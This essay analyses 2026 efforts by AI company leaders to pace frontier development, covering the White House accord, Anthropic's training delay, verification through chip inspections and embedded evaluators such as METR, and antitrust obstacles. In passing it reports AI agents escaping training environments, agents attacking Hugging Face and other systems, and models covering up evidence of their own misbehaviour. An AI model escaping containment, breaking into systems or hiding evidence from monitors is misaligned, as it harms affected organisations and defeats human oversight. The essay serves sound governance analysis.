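| 10 a.m. | Amodei | AI companies must slow down | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| 11 a.m. | Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | No stock market listing in 2026; embedded evaluators soon afterwards |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing specific |

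Musk's reply was the most surprising, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he gave up nothing by making it. Altman gave up more by putting off a public offering, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors later that month. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

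Amodei could have used the Hugging Face incident against Altman. In February he had told his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "safety theater". But in September he wrote that it would be a mistake to see the incident as one company's failure, admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe ones, and said every company should act as if this one had been its own. This doesn't show that Amodei had come to trust Altman, but it made the plan easier for Altman to endorse. Reagan's officials avoided gloating over Soviet concessions for much the same reason.

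### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Sundar Pichai signed for Google instead of Hassabis. Brockman signed for OpenAI the same day Altman presented new products at the company's developer conference. Only two of the four men who had spoken on 12 September signed the accord, and one of them had once refused to work with Brockman.

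The text fits on one page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
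2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls as well.
4. **An independent committee of the board** hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirement. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Elbert Gary had relied on a similar moral obligation at his dinners for steelmakers.

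The accord's biggest omission is that it does not call for slower development, although Amodei and Altman had both done so. It also sets no penalty for breaking it, and the auditors report to each company's own board, so a company would not learn from them whether its rivals were keeping their word. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

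Rivals learn almost nothing from a company's signature on such a document. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a competitor will hold back. A competitor that means to hold back would certainly sign, and one that means to race would sign 95 per cent of the time, because refusing the president would do it more harm than signing. Once the competitor signs, Anthropic's estimate should rise only to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent. The accord's controls might still make individual models safer, and the regular meetings might lead to a stronger agreement.

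The accord did not end the quarrel either. On the day of the signing, The Atlantic published its account of the split, in which people who know Amodei and Altman said the two still despised each other. The following week, Altman acknowledged that he and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal

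The next steps came from companies acting alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and related work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit.

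Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, the delay could use up nearly half of its lead.

A six-week delay at one company may hardly slow the industry, since competitors can keep going, so the delay is more useful as a costly signal than as a safety measure. Suppose that a company that intends to hold back would accept such a delay 60 per cent of the time, and one that intends to race would do so 20 per cent of the time. If a rival was 50 per cent confident that the company intended to hold back, it should be 75 per cent confident after the company accepts the delay. In the earlier model of restraint, 75 per cent is enough for the rival to hold back too if verification is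 good, but not if there is none.

Two things weaken the signal. Better security protects Anthropic's own property, so even a company with no interest in restraint might want it. Anthropic could also afford to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it had raised $81 billion 11 days earlier in the largest initial public offering on record. But early in the year Anthropic had dropped a promise to hold back a model on its own if it did not know how to make that model safe, so its decision to delay alone in November is some evidence that its position had changed again.

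Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, the score OpenAI had published the week before. They also said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained, and that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

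OpenAI's essay supports shared limits but does not match Anthropic's new steps. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since OpenAI says it has already paused once, but a rival could not rely on the proposal as it stands.

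In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of frontier development generally. Regulators could block a company from training or releasing a model above a certain capability if its safety had not kept up. But he opposes a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the technology first.

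### What moved them

Rapport explains very little of this. Amodei and Altman showed no sign of liking or trusting each other more in September than in February, and they still published separate proposals in November. Private discussions may have helped with the timing, but the leaders have not said what happened in them.

Fear after the summer's incidents is a better explanation, at least for the two companies that did the most. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons. OpenAI paused its training after a different escape, before it had any agreement with its rivals. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do that. Fear explains Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements less well, since they came with no comparable action.

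Employees probably influenced when the leaders spoke. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon resigned, and it took its central phrase from the staff petition. He has also described using recruitment to put pressure on other companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can influence a rival without any relationship between their leaders, because both need the same researchers. But he has an obvious interest in believing that his own strategy works.

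The threat of legislation was also at its strongest that week. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. This motive explains the accord particularly well, because the accord let the companies show concern and let Trump avoid new rules. It explains Amodei less well, since he has kept asking Congress for stricter rules and wants states to be free to go further.

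Sacks had a different objection. He suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", shaping regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. On the night of 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was a bid for capture or "an election-season psyop". He also argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

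Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge, and so has OpenAI, if its account of the September pause is complete. Neither case rules out self-interest. A company that sincerely fears its own models would accept a few weeks' delay, but so might one that expects regulation anyway and wants influence over the rules.

The earlier model of restraint may explain why the leaders agreed so readily in public but then did so little together. If an incident convinces a company that winning the race could be disastrous, it might come to value mutual restraint more than racing alone. It could then sincerely call for a joint slowdown, and would prefer to hold back if it could count on the others to do the same. But without verification, it would need to be about 86 per cent confident in their restraint before holding back itself, and Amodei seems to trust Altman much less than that.

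## How an agreement between AI companies could be verified

The American inspectors who visited Soviet bases in 1988 had lists of missiles and could count what was there. An agreement to pace AI development would instead limit activities, most of them software running in buildings full of identical machines. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, and argue that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Checking a slowdown is easier than that, because an inspector doesn't need to understand a model to find out whether a company has started training it.

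The difficulty depends on what the companies agree to limit:

| Limit on | Evidence | What a company could hide | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip sales, electricity use, computing logs, staff | A run under a false label, or on undeclared chips | Size of the run, training methods |
| Using AI for research | Logs of AI agents' work, staff surveys, rate of improvement | What the work was for | Research plans and results |
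| Releasing models | The release itself, outside tests | A stronger model in use inside the company | Few |

### Training runs and chips

Companies train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips. If a training run needed 100,000 chips and each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the total would be 150 megawatts, which a company could not hide from its electricity supplier. But the chips would draw much the same power if they were answering customers' questions, so power use shows that a data centre is busy but not whether it is training a model.

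Baker sketches a system for verifying AI treaties that borrows from nuclear inspections. Governments would declare where their advanced chips are. Inspectors would then look for secret sites, chips on their way to them, and tampering with chips at known sites. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for checking nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which is a precedent for governments that might object to revealing where their data centres are.

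Inspectors can detect a banned run at a declared site by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 4 per cent, for a banned run. If inspectors pick 100 chips at random and can tell what each has been doing, they have a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 20,000. This sampling would miss all 20,000 if they were at an undeclared site.

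The inspectors also need to trust the record of what each chip did, but at present the company writes its own logs. Baker proposes building mechanisms into the chips to confirm whether a run followed the rules without revealing the company's data or code. The neutron detectors that distinguished between types of Soviet missile through a closed canister worked on the same principle. In 2023 Baker thought the chip mechanisms were feasible but still needed substantial research to make them private, secure and affordable.

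Baker's system is for governments, which can order a company to let inspectors in, whereas a company has no right to enter a rival's data centre. Chipmakers and cloud companies do have some of the relevant information, since they know how many chips they have sold or rented out. Anthropic rents a data centre from Elon Musk, a rival, who can presumably see how much power the chips there use.

A limit on pretraining alone would also not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing this stage down after the summer's incidents. Reinforcement learning is probably easier than pretraining to spread over several smaller sites, which would make it harder for outsiders to detect.

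### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Amodei also wants to limit recursive self-improvement, so somebody would have to measure how much AI accelerates AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to do this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

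Anthropic had already published its own figure in an August Risk Report on its models. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both versions were defensible, but they gave quite different impressions.

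Measurement error would be a serious problem for an agreement with a limit of 2. Suppose an evaluator's estimates have a standard error of 0.3. A company whose true figure was 2.3 would appear to comply about one time in six, and a company at 1.7 would appear to cheat just as often. A complete ban, like the INF Treaty's, avoids disputes over such estimates. But nobody proposes banning all use of AI in AI research, and a speed limit would always lead to arguments about measurement.

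Logs of AI agents' actions are more concrete evidence, but there are a great many. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and its own model, Claude, reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass. This search found no further cases as serious.

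METR's request for files led to the discovery of an incident before METR had examined anything. The incident also shows the risk of relying on logs, because the company was apparently trying to find such incidents and still missed one. A company that wanted to hide something could do so much more easily. In October METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

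### Limits on release

A ban on releasing models before a certain date would be the easiest limit to check, since a company cannot sell a model in secret. It would also do the least to slow development, because a company's researchers could still use its best unreleased model to speed up work on the next one.

Limits based on capability, like those OpenAI proposed in November, also need testing. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that an agent's abilities depend partly on the software around the model, called a harness. With a better harness, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. A model could therefore pass a test in March and exceed the limit in June without further training. Solaiman added that results are hard to compare because evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that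 store what it has learned. The weights are among a company's most valuable secrets.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can see a company's buildings and products, but not its logs or plans. In his September essay, Amodei called embedding evaluators inside companies the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

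Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had attacked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR is free to publish its results, and Anthropic says it has no veto over them. But Anthropic can have certain kinds of sensitive information removed. These were fixed in advance, though Anthropic judges which passages they cover.

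Other companies have accepted outside scrutiny, mostly for shorter periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. xAI did not take part. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These visits tested the safeguards, but three weeks is too short to check whether a company is keeping a promise that lasts for months.

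### What outside reviews have found

METR has often accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk while criticising the evidence for them. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

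The October review covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions.

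For the November assessment, METR saw much more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. The redactions are partly a result of better access, because an evaluator that sees more confidential information has more that it can't publish. Anthropic said they were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. But an agreement would have to reassure those same developers. OpenAI can read METR's conclusion about Anthropic but can't check most of the reasoning, so it has to trust METR instead of Amodei.

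That is probably an improvement, given what the heads of the two companies think of each other. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it isn't enough. She argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so readers can judge it themselves. Competitors would benefit too, because they learn about each other mainly from published work, and legal and social obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. Her argument is strongest for safety methods and weaker for evidence about a company's pace of research, which the company has most reason to keep from its rivals.

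Verification also needs to be fast. On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's finding came 16 weeks after 15 July, which is long enough for a cheating company to build a substantial lead. METR's assessment of research speed in October took only about a month to appear, which suggests that evaluators already inside a company can report faster.

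### Who pays, appoints and removes the evaluator

Soviet inspectors worked for the Soviet government, so nobody expected them to be lenient with the Americans. Anthropic, by contrast, chose its own evaluators. It says that independent evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that had received money from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in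 Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR told the press it had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The objection about money seems the weakest of these. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive the loss of a $10 million grant. The objection about social ties is harder to dismiss, although METR's reviews have been fairly blunt about Anthropic's evidence. Gyges's most serious point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisor for asking awkward questions. An evaluator that knows it can lose its access has a reason to be cautious in its criticism, even if nobody threatens it.

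Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto findings addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic also plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to help fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. Rivals would have more reason to believe an evaluator if a government or several companies together had appointed them and the company under inspection could not remove them.

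An evaluator that works inside several companies also becomes a target for thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If more companies give METR access, it will hold more valuable secrets, and companies that worry about leaks will be less willing to let it in.

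### Employees as witnesses

Employees can tell an evaluator things that logs do not show, such as whether a "safety experiment" is really a way to build a stronger model. Whether they talk depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

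The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern with an evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, employees who read about the case may hesitate to tell an evaluator anything the company has not cleared. An agreement between companies would need to specify in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and protect staff who share that information.

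### Duties under state law

Three American states have imposed binding duties on AI companies. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, summarises these duties, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives more detail on those in Illinois.

- **California** has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its law, SB 53, also protects whistleblowers.
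- **New York's** RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- **Illinois** passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, a requirement that no other state had made before.

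These laws apply to companies whether or not their leaders get on, and they bind the next chief executive too. But they are fairly weak tools for a slowdown. They deal with how developers manage risk and do not limit how fast AI improves, so a company could follow all three and still race. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A yearly audit is also slow in an industry where a lead lasts a few months.

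Illinois may matter most as a precedent. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one, and that the two governments allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. If auditors are already visiting AI companies in 2028, lawmakers could add a check on training runs without first having to win the argument for access. Nuclear inspectors gained some of their strongest powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

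### China

American companies would be reluctant to slow down for long if Chinese companies did not, and neither METR nor Illinois can inspect a data centre in China. In September 2026 the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Like the line set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963, it could help the two governments avoid misreading an emergency. If an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But each government will report only what it chooses to, so the hotline cannot show whether either country is slowing AI development.

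In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A*, a much more ambitious idea. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. Each side would see essentially all of the other's AI research, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment the other's researchers could. If one side found something alarming, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

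Under *Plan A*, companies would have few research secrets left, so inspectors would no longer have to work out what a company was hiding. Cheating would be much harder, but each company would have to give its rival any research that gave it a lead, and a company that thinks it is ahead would have the most to lose. In the version of the earlier model that includes the harm from exposing secrets, inspection made agreement harder once that harm rose above about 0.57, and for an AI company the harm could easily be greater.

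### What could be checked today

Anthropic's promises of 30 November are a useful test case for verification. METR's team could probably confirm now that pretraining of the next model has not begun, because a run of that size involves many staff and chips. But the team would need to see the schedules for all of Anthropic's computing, and access similar to that of the risk assessment staff may not include them.

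The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in its research would be harder to check. Access logs would show who used the model and when, but they would be less useful for showing why. The same experiment can improve both a model's safety and its abilities, so an evaluator would have to read some of the work and talk to the people who did it.

OpenAI would still have to rely on METR's word for both. Its rivals have mainly OpenAI's own account of its pause in September. If OpenAI admitted evaluators on the terms that Anthropic has accepted, the two companies could agree not to begin any pretraining run above a certain size before a certain date, and each could be reasonably confident that the other was complying. The other frontier companies would also have to join, or be far enough behind not to matter.

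A limit on how much AI is allowed to speed up research is not ready to be included in an agreement between rivals. METR's staff had deep access to one willing company and still could not publish most of the evidence for their estimate. An unwilling company could dispute such an estimate for longer than its lead would last.

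## How company founders differ from heads of state as negotiators

The head of an AI company needs fewer people's consent to make an agreement than a president does, since a president can sign a treaty and then fail to get it approved at home. But governments are free to sign treaties with each other, while a company head may break the law by agreeing with a competitor to slow down. Company heads also have more rivals than Cold War leaders did, know them better, and can lose their best staff to them. A few of these differences make rapport between leaders more useful, but most make it less useful.

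### Who can commit a company

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so getting along with Brezhnev in Vienna did Carter little good. A company head answers to a board, to investors and sometimes to a parent company. These arrangements vary so much that one AI leader may be far more able than another to keep the same promise.

Sam Altman's position at OpenAI turned out to depend on its staff. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed him as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It named two interim replacements within three days. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and by Wednesday Altman was back with a mostly new board. Reuters reported at the time that the old board had also asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to take over OpenAI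 and merge the two companies, and that he declined. If a rival had reached a private understanding with Altman the day before his dismissal, it could not have held anyone to it that weekend.

Amodei is better protected from investors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the structure in Anthropic's stock market filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Investors who dislike a slowdown can therefore sell their shares but can hardly vote it down. Amodei still has to keep the confidence of his co-founders and of the directors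 the trust elects.

Elon Musk has the most freedom to commit his company. He runs xAI's parent company, SpaceX, and has long held most of its votes. Demis Hassabis has much less freedom. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for more independence without getting it. Hassabis could endorse a slowdown in September 2026, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord. A rival who got on well with Hassabis would have an advocate inside Google, but would not have the company's commitment.

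Rapport can achieve more when one person controls a company, but if it fails, there is less to hold the founders to their promises. Musk, for example, can make or drop a commitment for xAI by himself. George W. Bush had to give six months' notice to leave the ABM Treaty, whereas a private promise between two founders may have no notice period and may not even be written down.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

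Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two drug companies shared a laboratory, for example, a court would ask whether patients got new medicines sooner or just paid more. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering any justification.

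A joint pause closely resembles a limit on output because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Felstead (2026) warns in a legal analysis for Lawfare, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that a court could therefore treat a pause as illegal per se, however dangerous the models were.

Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even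 if the federal government does not.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which companies stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Version | Why companies stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
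| Pausing agreement | They have promised each other to stop | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each has promised a shared auditor to stop, even if the model that failed is a rival's | In between |
| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | None |

Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk but requires the most trust, because no company has promised its rivals anything. Felstead points out that commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to work, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Antitrust law therefore discourages agreements with inspections and leaves companies with informal ones, which depend much more on what their leaders think of each other.

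In the earlier model of restraint, *c* is the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors, and a company needs confidence of at least (2 + *c*)/3 that its rival will show restraint. The risk of a lawsuit adds to *c* and so raises this threshold. If exposed secrets contribute 0.5 and expected legal trouble another 0.5, then *c* is 1 and the threshold is also 1, which means the company would have to be certain of its rival's restraint.

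OpenAI has made an unusual promise of this kind. Its charter, published in 2018 while Amodei worked there, says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably need the other company's consent, and so might count as an illegal agreement. The charter also does not define a safety-conscious project, so if OpenAI's leaders distrusted a rival, they could easily decide that it did not qualify.

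### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety conversations. Governments would have to permit these conversations but not take part in them. A waiver that covered only conversations would protect the leaders' meetings, but not necessarily a slowdown agreed there. It would not protect the meetings in Europe, where the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

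Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for illegally agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. It also cites Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies showed they knew the legal risk when they asked for a waiver, but do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

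The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, since Musk and Hassabis offered nothing specific and nobody set a date or a limit. But if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand private messages, as lawyers did in the no-hire cases. Henry Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin could settle matters by telephone without the risk of a customer suing them. Company heads therefore have a good reason to avoid such private contact, which makes rapport harder to build and riskier to use.

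American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He said this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration also sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Opposition in Congress has been less uniform. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had worked on a narrow exemption earlier in the year.

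Felstead proposes narrower remedies. Congress could amend a law on joint research, under which courts already judge such projects by the rule of reason, to cover pauses with specific safety triggers and a time limit. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, though this would protect only the sharing of warnings, not a pause. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC could reissue the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more open to guidelines than to an exemption. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a specific plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would prevent a private lawsuit like the one the four companies already face.

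Other lawyers think existing law is flexible enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts were anonymous and a business lobby chose them, so their views are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. It is also easier to believe that existing law allows joint testing than that it allows a joint slowdown.

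### A government above the companies

No court could order the United States or the Soviet Union to keep a treaty. Companies can normally rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but not contracts that break antitrust law. For now, companies that agreed to slow down would have no more legal protection if one of them cheated than the superpowers had.

The American government could change this by ordering all the companies to slow down. Felstead notes that such a law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Altman would not need to trust Amodei if both faced the same inspectors and penalties.

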